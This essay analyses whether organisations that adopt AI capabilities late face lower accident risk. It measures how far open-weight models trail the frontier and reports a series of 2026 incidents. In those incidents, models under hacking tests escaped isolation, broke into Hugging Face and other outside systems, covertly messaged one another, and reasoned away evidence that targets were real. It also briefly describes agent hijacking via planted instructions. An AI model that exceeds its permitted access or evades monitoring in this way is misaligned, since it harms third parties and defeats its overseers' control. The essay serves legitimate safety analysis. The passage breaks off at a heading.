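# Diffusion lag and the accident risk of late AI adopters

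## The argument that later adopters are safer, and what it must show

Diffusion is the spread of a technology from the actor that first has it to others who build or use it. It has often been quick in artificial intelligence (AI). About a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model of unprecedented size, researchers at the Chinese company Huawei released one of comparable size. Within another half-year, roughly six developers had done the same, according to AI Safety Fundamentals, a teaching programme on AI risk. Diffusion matters for safety because when many organisations have a system that can do serious damage, one of them may be careless or unlucky.

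An accident here means serious harm that an AI system causes without its developer or user intending it, including harm from a system that pursues its task or its goals in unwanted ways. The frontier is the most capable AI systems at a given time. A late adopter builds, hosts or deploys a capability well after the first actor had it. The diffusion lag is the time between when the first actor reaches a capability and when a given later actor, or a wide group, reaches it.

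Suppose that n actors hold a dangerous capability, and that each has the same probability p of causing an accident in a stated period, say a year. This p is the hazard. One holder gets through the year without an accident with probability 1 − p. If the holders' fortunes are independent, all of them get through with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one accident is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With a hazard of 1% and a hundred holders, that comes to 63%. Ten holders give 9.6%, and three hundred give 95%. (Plain multiplication, 100 × 1%, gives the average number of accidents, which is one. For small numbers the two figures nearly coincide.)

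A hazard figure means little without a time period. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper about an irreversible loss of human control over AI, uses a monthly rate. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which makes the probability of catastrophe within the year 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%.

Accidents are rarely fully independent. If all hundred holders run copies of one model with the same flaw, their accidents will tend to happen together. In the extreme case, either every copy fails or none does, so the chance of at least one accident stays at 1%, but that event would be a hundred accidents at once. For harms so large that even one case is unacceptable, the 63% figure is therefore too high when holders share flaws.

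The formula also gives every holder the same p, so it treats the hundredth actor to get the capability, perhaps years after the first, as just as dangerous as the first. One objection is that people learn from experience, so later holders should be safer. If the last ninety holders were each a tenth as dangerous as the first ten, the 63% would drop to about 17%.

### The premises and the test

Spelled out, the case for discounting late adopters has four premises.

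1. Failures become known. Early holders have accidents and near misses, word gets out, and engineers work out the causes.
2. Safeguards mature, and later holders get them. A safeguard is a measure in or around a model that prevents or limits harm, such as safety training, monitoring or isolation from the internet.
3. Outside defences spread. A hospital, for instance, patches the flaws through which a straying AI system could have entered its network. (The policy researcher Helen Toner calls the window for such preparation an "adaptation buffer".)
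4. All this happens within the diffusion lag.

Any one of the three benefits would lower a late adopter's hazard somewhat, so the argument still holds if one or two of them are absent. But the benefits must arrive before adoption, because a later one would not reduce the hazard in the adopter's first months or years. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, make the same assumption about timing when they argue that slower proliferation gives people time to establish safety practices before more actors reach the frontier. They also describe how this can fail if capabilities change too fast for developers to test and install new protections in time.

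The safety delay is the time between a capability's first appearance and the point at which someone knows how to use it safely. The argument can hold only if this delay is shorter than the diffusion lag. If it is longer, late adopters adopt the capability while the danger is still at or near its height.

An adopter that gets a capability twelve months after the first holder can, in principle, run it safely from the start if engineers need only six months to learn how. If they need three years, the adopter spends its first two years running something that nobody knows how to run safely, and so do other holders for as long as they have it before then. Suppose one new holder appears each month, and each has a 1% chance of an accident before engineers learn to run the capability safely. If learning takes six months, six holders are exposed, and the chance of at least one accident is about 6%.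 If it takes three years, thirty-six are exposed, and the chance is about 30%, even before allowing for the longer time each spends exposed.

Passing this test is necessary for the full discount, but not sufficient. The safety delay ends when anyone knows how to use the capability safely, even if that is a single laboratory with no reason to publish. The late adopter still has to hear of the method, afford it and apply it. There is also no reason to expect the same delay for every kind of failure. Engineers might learn within weeks how to stop a system from deleting files by mistake, but take years to learn how to tell whether it behaves well only while someone is watching.

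### Where the idea comes from

An early version of the optimistic view concerns nuclear weapons. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports on three workshops that the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, held in 2017 with AI researchers and nuclear-security specialists. Participants agreed that the riskiest time comes immediately after AI makes something new possible, such as tracking an adversary's missile launchers or advising leaders on whether to escalate. Errors and misunderstandings are relatively likely during this "break-in period". The risk should fall later, because the system becomes more reliable or because its users come to understand its limits, and the system may eventually make fewer errors than people doing the same job. This expectation came with the condition that the main capabilities emerge in peacetime,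 when developers may have time to keep improving a system after a military could first field it.

That is the judgement of at most fifty people about systems that did not yet exist, so it is only informed opinion. It also concerns a capability that ages while a few states hold it, and is little evidence about what happens as more actors acquire it. To conclude that late adopters are safer, one must also show that a newcomer starts with the understanding others have already reached, instead of going through its own break-in period.

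Two years later, Bergal (2020) considered the opposite timing in *AGI in a vulnerable world*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Bergal worried that a very large number of people might become able to build dangerous AGI before anyone could build a safe version. She thought this particularly likely if safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI, which would lengthen the safety delay. Her other conditions mostly shorten the diffusion lag: progress depends more on software than on computing power, individuals' computing power grows quickly while unsafe AGI needs only a modest extension of existing techniques, and organisations fail to keep their software secret. Her evidence was her impression that small teams in machine learning at the time followed close behind large organisations and reproduced their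 results with far fewer resources.

Bergal added a related case that complicates the simple comparison of delays. Someone builds safe AGI first, but its advantage in defence is too small to protect against the unsafe AGI that others build soon afterwards. These late adopters are dangerous even though the safety delay ended before they arrived, because knowing how to build AGI safely doesn't oblige them to do so, or protect anyone else if they don't.

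She closed with the thought that AGI is much more likely to go badly if more than a small number of well-resourced actors can create it. How much the number of actors matters depends heavily on each one's chance of causing a disaster. If that chance is 1 in 100, three holders produce a 3% chance of disaster and a hundred produce 63%. If it is 1 in 2, three holders already produce 88%, and a fourth raises that only to 94%. Even when each holder's chance is low, later holders could matter less if the first few used their lead to stop them or to protect everyone from them. This would be true whether or not late adopters had become more careful.

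The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave a reason for optimism that is close to the first premise. In *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, an account of his conversation with AI Impacts researchers, he gave a 90% chance that AI systems would be safe without additional intervention, largely because he expected development to be gradual and researchers to fix safety problems as they came up.

The AI Safety Fundamentals team compared how quickly risky AI capabilities spread with how long it takes to make them safe, using the terms "rapid diffusion" and "delayed safety". They gave two reasons to expect safety to lag: such delays are common in many industries, and people may need the risky capabilities as testbeds and tools before they can solve the safety problems. During the delay, many actors can unintentionally deploy something catastrophic, and a minority of them, perhaps only one with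 good intentions, may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Once the delay ends, the team suggested, risk may fall sharply, because actors have less incentive to deploy unsafe AI and because safe AI may make society more resilient. On this account, slowing the spread or speeding up the safety work would make the late-adopter argument more likely to hold.

The four premises cover what a late adopter can know and obtain, but not the incentives that the team stresses. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models states that must decide whether to deploy a technology before learning how to minimise its risks. When the rivals are only moderately adversarial, or the lagging state is not very capable, that state does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. When the rivalry is bitter, the lagging state may skip safeguards instead.

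### Per use, per holder and in total

People who say that later adopters are "safer" may have any of three quantities in mind, and these can move in opposite directions.

Risk per use is the chance that one task ends in an accident, while risk per holder, the p of the formula, also depends on how many tasks the holder runs. At one chance in a million per task, a holder who runs 10,000 tasks a year has an annual hazard of about 1%. If the risk per task falls tenfold but the holder runs a hundred times as many tasks, the hazard rises to almost 10%, so the holder is more dangerous even though each task is safer.

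Total risk also depends on the number of holders. If ten holders each have a 1% chance of an accident, the chance of at least one accident is 9.6%. Adding two hundred late adopters who are each five times safer, at 0.2%, raises that chance to 39%, making an accident about four times as likely as before. To show that diffusion is harmless, the argument must therefore show that risk per adopter falls faster than the number of adopters grows, not just that each late adopter is safer.

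A late adopter's share of the accidents by any fixed date can also be misleading, because it has had fewer months than the first holder to cause one. This would lower its share even if it were just as careless.

### What counts as an accident

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), sorts severe AI harms by their cause. In misuse, a user deliberately has the system cause harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend. Mistakes are harms that the system did not foresee, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and systems, with no single one at fault. Accidents, as the term is used here, cover both misalignment and mistakes.

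The late-adopter argument looks stronger for mistakes than for misalignment. Shah and colleagues expect testing and other standard safety engineering to reduce mistakes drastically, and one organisation can pass such lessons to another. A misaligned system may behave well under test, so a clean record among early adopters is weaker evidence that the problem has gone away.

Other writers define accidents more narrowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat misalignment as a separate risk. They expect developers and deployers, under pressure from markets and regulators, to keep accidents in check. They acknowledge that this might be too optimistic, for instance if a relatively inconspicuous deployer lost control of an AI agent that then copied itself, but they classify that case as misalignment and call catastrophic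 misalignment speculative. Loss of control by an inconspicuous deployer is close to the central case for late adopters, since most of them are inconspicuous.

Misuse needs a separate analysis because a malicious user looks for undefended targets and removes safeguards, while a well-meaning late adopter wants the safeguards to work. Evidence about misuse is still relevant to accidents when both depend on the same mechanism, such as how fast hospitals patch their software. Agent hijacking involves both misuse and accident. An outsider plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, diverting the agent from its user's task. The outsider intends harm, but the developer and the user do not, so the result is an accident from the adopter's side.

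### Late with what, and late in what role

The argument is easiest to make for a fixed capability, such as the ability to break into a weakly defended network. An actor that gains this ability two years after the first holder can draw on a world with two years' experience of it. But an actor that stays two years behind the frontier adopts new capabilities each year, and a new safety delay may begin whenever one of them brings unfamiliar ways of failing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* makes a similar distinction between danger that accrues every month a model of a given capability is in the world and danger that accrues with every gain in capability. A latecomer that stays at an old capability adds to the first kind, while one that keeps improving its own models plausibly adds to both.

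Late adopters also differ in what they do with the technology. A late developer trains its own system and has to build safeguards into it or copy them from others. A host runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. It starts with whatever safeguards the original developer left in and can remove them, either deliberately or through careless retraining. A deployer uses someone else's system, often through the developer's own service, where the developer can keep monitoring it and correcting faults.

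Late adopters also differ in how long they lag. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that AI changes the labour market slowly because firms must build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators. They do not extend this to misuse, since an attacker does not need to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. Nor does a small team with good intentions and a downloaded model. A hospital may take years to bring an AI agent into its wards, and its suppliers and regulators can learn a good deal in that time, but the small team can run a model with the same capability on the day someone publishes the weights.

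## Measuring how far late adopters trail the frontier

Comparing the diffusion lag with the safety delay requires an estimate of the lag. Most published estimates are for open-weight models, because anyone can test them and their release dates are public. Testers usually take an open-weight model's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), find the first closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) that scored at least as well, and count the time between the two releases.

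*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this method to a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. When the Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. K3.1 Pro still led the open-weight models on 3 December, 93 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached that score. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, came out on 1 December, 175 days behind the frontier. The lags of older flagships fall in the same range, at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3.

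The 64 days are how long Moonshot took to catch up, and the 93 days are how old the best downloadable model's abilities had become. That age grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better model, so averaging it over all days gives a higher figure than averaging over releases. Nobody can tell from either number when an open-weight model will match today's leader, Claude Fable 5.2, which had 368 points on 3 December against Kimi's 337.

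### One model, seven measurements

GLM-5.2 is a good example because several groups compared it with closed models. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), a Beijing developer, published the model's weights on 16 June 2026.

The US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), borrows a statistical model from school exams. Model i has an ability θᵢ, task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

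1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together from a table of results, on a scale where a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. This makes models comparable even if they took partly different tests. CAISI then looks for an earlier model of similar ability. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the match was OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists GPT-5.2's release date as 11 December 2025, so GLM-5.2 was 187 days behind, or about six months. On hacking tasks alone, the match was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, so the lag was 131 days, a little over four months.

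Other testers estimate different lags for the same model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a public general index. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, tested the long jobs that people now give to AI agents, such as software engineering and web research. The UK AI Security Institute used both short hacking exercises and long simulated attacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

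| Source of the comparison | Tests | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai itself | Standard coding benchmarks | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months at most |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Public general index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Agent tasks | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
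| CAISI | All fields together | GPT-5.2 | 6.1 months |
| UK AISI | Long simulated attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7 months |

These estimates differ so much that whether the late-adopter argument holds depends on which one is used. Suppose engineers need five months to learn how to run a capability safely. Z.ai's figures imply that someone who downloads GLM-5.2 on its first day gets the capability at least three months before that period ends, while the simulated attack implies that they get it well over a month after.

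### Why the answers differ

The measured gap depends heavily on whether the test is public or private. Developers can train their models on a public benchmark or on tasks that resemble it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 slightly outscored Claude Opus 4.8 (91.4% to 90.9%) on GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%.

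The contrast is starker for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026. DeepSeek's own results put it about two months behind the frontier, level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but CAISI estimated the lag at about eight months, which made it level with GPT-5. On CAISI's ability scale it scored 800, against 1,260 for GPT-5.5. Every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so a 460-point gap multiplies them by about 14. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve roughly 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

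CAISI committed itself to its tests in advance, so it did not pick them to make DeepSeek look bad. Still, only two of the nine are non-public, and one of those, ARC-AGI-2, is the only test of abstract reasoning. CAISI weights its five fields equally, so about a fifth of the comparison hangs on that single test, where DeepSeek's model scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. Eight months may be somewhat too long, but two is almost certainly too short. (On the index in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, DeepSeek V4 Pro has the smallest lag on record, at 2.2 months.)

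The measured lag tends to be longer on long tasks. Each of UK AISI's 70 short exercises tests a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. Its best-known long test, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about five months behind the frontier on the short exercises. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not a frontier model for hacking even then.

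UK AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them and cannot tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The distinction matters less for accidents, since a system that cannot sustain a long plan is also less able to do extensive damage by itself. UK AISI also made little effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, which makes them look slightly further behind than they are.

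A tester must also decide what counts as having a capability. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a model well short of the frontier, though it gives no lag in months. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. In a test of 41 known flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages, it never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so in 20 cases on average.

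Yet Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven out of ten for the best closed models. It had caught up if one success in ten counts as having the capability, but not if the standard is the reliability of the closed models. The looser standard gives a shorter lag and is probably the right one for accidents, because someone who runs a system thousands of times will see its occasional successes too.

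What counts as a match can change the measured lag, even within one dataset. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI researchers took the best open-weight model on a general index and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. They used a generous standard, counting the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of simulated redraws of the benchmark scores, and the average lag was four months. When they required the open model to have a higher score outright, the average rose to six months.

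Some testers measure a gap in ability first and convert it into time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open and closed models by the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a task takes a person. If the closed models' task length doubles every T months and is r times that of the open models, the lag is T × log₂ r. With a doubling time of 5.5 months and a ratio of 1.74, the lag is 4.4 months. If the frontier sped up and task length doubled every three months, the same gap in ability would mean a lag of only 2.4 months.

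Measuring the lag from a capability's release understates it, because developers have a model before they sell it. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. They assume Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, which would mean 114 days passed before it released Claude Fable 5. Adding those 114 days to a four-month lag almost doubles it. Followers also have their models before releasing them, so the correction is smaller between developers, but it applies in full to someone who has to wait for published weights.

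### Hacking, and whether the lag is shrinking

The most careful estimates of the lag are for hacking ability. The tests are mainly about misuse, but the same ability determines how much damage a system could do if it went astray. UK AISI found that the two models it tested in 2026 trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

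In October 2026, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The best open-weight model by then was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April), and warn that some scores are based on only a few tests. Epoch counted back from October, but Z.ai had planned to publish the weights around the end of August. Counting from then gives a lag of about four to six months, close to UK AISI's range.

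Anthropic's researchers provide a rare estimate of the lag for a fixed capability. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, as the first model that could build sophisticated, complete cyberattacks by itself. Five months later, the researchers judged that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. GLM-5.3 does not match Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI scores at 165, but an adopter that needs only the basic ability does not have to wait for a model that does.

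The lag has probably shortened for hacking, but its direction elsewhere is uncertain. UK AISI's comparison covers like with like, but only for hacking. Cloutier and colleagues find that the lag roughly halves with each new type of model. An open-weight model took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the first of the reliable agents. However, they have only three types of model to go on, and they chose their benchmarks partly by taste. On Epoch AI's general index, the lag rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, but this is weak evidence of a trend because the earlier figure averages almost three years and the later one five months.

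### What makes the lag longer or shorter

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) identifies computing power as the biggest influence on how far followers trail the frontier. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Followers make up some of the difference by copying. Several developers had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, and a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months. But a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months for the training run. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag is shorter than that, so Moonshot must have been well into developing it when Claude Fable 5.1 came out.

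Followers can also train on a leader's outputs, a method often called distillation. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that this makes computing power go several times further, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage but not remove it. The benefit varies by skill. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 92.8% on a mathematics benchmark, close to R1's 97.3%, but only 49.1% on GPQA Diamond, where R1 scored 71.5%. Distillation therefore shortens the lag most for narrow skills, so a late adopter's model could match the leader's in one dangerous skill while trailing it badly in general competence.

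Theft would shorten the lag much more. Someone who stole a finished model's weights could skip the training run and the research behind it, and might have the model working within days. The published estimates would not include a stolen model, because they cover only released models.

Chip controls can lengthen the lag by slowing developers, but they don't restrict weights that anyone can already download. About 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Chinese developers have eased the shortage by smuggling chips and renting computing power abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets the renting by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS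 Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). Unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) said that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses the rented computing power entirely.

Developers sometimes lengthen the lag on purpose. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders at first, which also kept followers from training on its outputs. Z.ai announced a two-week delay for GLM-5.3's weights while it worked on the model's safety and security controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Withholding weights altogether matters more than delaying them by a few weeks. Meta championed open models in 2024 but later moved towards closed ones, and Alibaba has shown signs of the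 same shift. If the strongest followers stopped publishing, the first of them might still trail the frontier by four months, but everyone who depends on their weights would wait much longer.

### From the first follower to hundreds of holders

Nearly all these estimates measure when the first follower arrives. A calculation with a hundred holders also requires arrival times for the tenth and the hundredth, which few people have tried to measure.

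There is little evidence on developers who train their own models. GPT-3's first six or so followers were spread over about half a year. In December 2026, the best American open-weight model was about three months further behind the frontier than the best Chinese one. Both cases suggest that developers catch up at different times, spread over several months, so the later ones have noticeably more time to learn than the first.

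Hosts are different, because hundreds of them can download a model on the day its weights appear. Large models need data-centre chips, but hosts can rent them. UK AISI estimated that one full attempt at a long simulated attack costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The hundredth host can therefore trail the frontier by barely longer than the first host does.

A host who wants to run a frontier-level model on a personal computer must wait for a smaller model to match the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card do so within a year or less. Small models often score well because of narrow skills, so the wait for equally broad abilities is probably longer. Deployers of a closed model can use it as soon as it is released, unless they or their regulators choose to wait.

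The lag that the late-adopter argument depends on is therefore shortest when someone publishes the weights of a capable model. For a large group of hosts, a reasonable central estimate is about six months after the first public release, with four to eight months plausible. Counting from when the first developer finished training might add three or four months, or more if that developer delayed the release.

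## Testing whether failures are found before others adopt

A lag of about six months protects a late adopter only if five things happen within it: a failure occurs, someone notices it, engineers work out what caused it, the people who know tell others, and those others change what they do. If any step is missing, the late adopter is as exposed as the first adopter was, however long it has waited. If each step independently had an 80% chance of happening in time, all five would do so only about 33% of the time.

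### What waiting can achieve at best

Software engineers have a formal version of the optimistic case. *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) showed that using a program and fixing the faults that appear puts an upper limit on its average failure rate. The limit depends only on the initial number of faults and the hours of use, so engineers can calculate it without knowing how often each fault causes a failure.

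Suppose a fault makes a program fail λ times an hour on average. The chance that it stays hidden through T hours of use is e^(−λT). If it shows itself, engineers remove it. If it stays hidden, it goes on causing λ failures an hour. After T hours, its expected contribution to the failure rate is therefore

λ × e^(−λT)

A fault with a high λ almost certainly shows up early, and a fault with a tiny λ hardly ever causes a failure, so the worst value lies in between. The derivative with respect to λ is e^(−λT)(1 − λT), which is zero when λ = 1/T. At that point the contribution is 1/(eT). No fault can contribute more, so N faults together contribute at most

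N / (eT)

After running for 10,000 hours, a program that started with 20 faults will fail on average at most once in about 1,360 hours. A late adopter that then runs it for 100 hours has at most a 7% chance of a failure.

Those 10,000 hours could come from a hundred holders who each run a copy for 100 hours and share every fault they find. If they don't share them, each has only its own 100 hours of evidence, and the ceiling is a hundred times higher.

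The prediction in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) depends on four assumptions. Whenever a fault causes a failure, someone detects and corrects the fault immediately. Removing one fault leaves the failure rates of the others unchanged. Each fault's failure rate stays constant, which requires later use to resemble earlier use. The faults do not overlap, so their failure rates add up.

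They also worked out that if each fault causes d failures before anyone notices and repairs it, the ceiling rises to Nd/(eT). With d = 10, the late adopter's 7% becomes about 51%.

AI models fit these assumptions badly. Developers usually correct a model by training it further, which can unintentionally change other behaviour, and users keep giving models new kinds of work. The ceiling also counts trivial and disastrous failures equally. In its favour, it is deliberately pessimistic, because it assumes that every fault has the worst possible failure rate. Bishop and Bloomfield's *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* gets a less pessimistic figure by assuming that the rates follow a log-normal distribution, in which they vary widely from fault to fault.

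### The 2026 testing incidents

A series of accidents in 2026 shows how the five steps work. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and had tried to isolate the test from the internet. The models escaped through weaknesses in OpenAI's research systems and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, to look for the test answers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in this on 21 July.

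Anthropic, Meta and Google later acknowledged that their models had also entered real organisations' systems during hacking tests, and OpenAI acknowledged a second case. All of these happened in tests built by one contractor, Irregular, where a misconfiguration had left an internet connection open. UK AISI had a separate incident in its own tests. All these incidents were accidents, because the models were trying to complete exercises testers had given them and nobody wanted them to attack outsiders. The damage was limited. Of the cases Anthropic first reported, the one with the most serious impact involved a model that took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data.

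| Developer or tester | When it happened | When the developer or tester found out | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, earliest case | January | August | 9 September |
| Anthropic, three cases | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Google, three cases | May | Late July | 18 September |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July, after warning signs from May | 19–20 July | 21 July |
| OpenAI, at Irregular | Not stated | 29 July | 4 August |
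| Meta | Not stated | Late July | 5 August |
| UK AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August |

Most of the delay came before anyone noticed the incidents. Anthropic's January case went unnoticed for about seven months, and the earliest of its other three cases for about three months. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), two of the three affected organisations had noticed nothing when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

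Even a deliberate search can miss a failure. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs but left out a set of records that it did not realise came from tests with internet access. It found the January case only while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic reported in September that it had then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious.

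The January case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. By 16 June anyone could download GLM-5.2, which both CAISI and UK AISI rated level with Opus 4.6 on hacking tests. Hosts had a model of similar hacking ability about two months before Anthropic learned of the failure. GLM-5.2 may not share Opus 4.6's flaws, but a host running it in a poorly sealed test had no warning from this case to check.

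### Noticing without understanding

An OpenAI team noticed two parts of the problem in late May, well before the break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another on 12 May, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission.

A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. OpenAI staff traced the activity to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that the models had taken control of an internal service. The responders closed the routes out that they knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders of the response did not know about the messages or understand what they meant. The models found another way out on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems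 by 11 July.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI linked its models to the intrusion on 20 July, when login details they had collected matched those Hugging Face had reported stolen. This was about eight weeks after the OpenAI team first noticed something wrong. In Bishop and Bloomfield's terms, d was well above one, even at a company with a security team, monitoring tools and complete records.

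Anthropic's first explanation was also incomplete. In July it described its cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told they were in a simulation and said they believed it. Six weeks later it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that the targets were real, and had pursued their task recklessly.

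The change came partly from experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through an incident and altered the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged the possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An adopter that acted only on the July explanation would have sealed its test environment and left the model's behaviour unchanged.

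### How one disclosure exposed other failures

After OpenAI went public on 21 July, other discoveries followed quickly. Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day and had identified three incidents by 24 July. It told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI about its second case on 29 July, and Meta and Google also heard before the end of the month. OpenAI's announcement led to the discovery of failures, some of them months old, at four companies in just over a week. This is good evidence for the first premise of the late-adopter argument, that failures become known, as long as somebody notices the first one and discloses it.

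Disclosure was less reliable. Google knew about its three cases in late July but confirmed them only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had found out. According to Willison (2026), in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, Google's reason was that its model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it identified the target as real. That is a reasonable standard for deciding whether to alarm the public, but other developers can learn as much from a near miss as from a disaster, so it is a poor standard for deciding what to share with them.

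Outsiders sometimes had to disclose failures. In September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software, in May. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then published six more incidents, the first reports under a new disclosure framework. The framework should make disclosure depend less on journalists and outside researchers, but it covers only what OpenAI finds and chooses to report.

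The developers acted on what they learned. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause in outside hacking tests of the company's unreleased models, monitoring that can stop a model as it acts, and new rules for outside testers. Under these rules, testers should check that a test really is offline before it starts, check that the model can complete the task by permitted means, and tell the model which systems it may attack.

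Anthropic had been tightening its security since early April, and at one point moved about 150 product engineers onto security, reliability and privacy. That effort had largely overlooked tests, especially those run by outside organisations. A company can therefore spend heavily on safety without checking the area where the next failure occurs.

Newer models also improved, but only partly. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. If those figures carried over to real use, a late adopter of the newer models would face somewhat less than half the original hazard per attempt. They may not, because before doing harm the models always wrote that the environment was simulated, which was true in the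 replication.

### Four companies and one contractor

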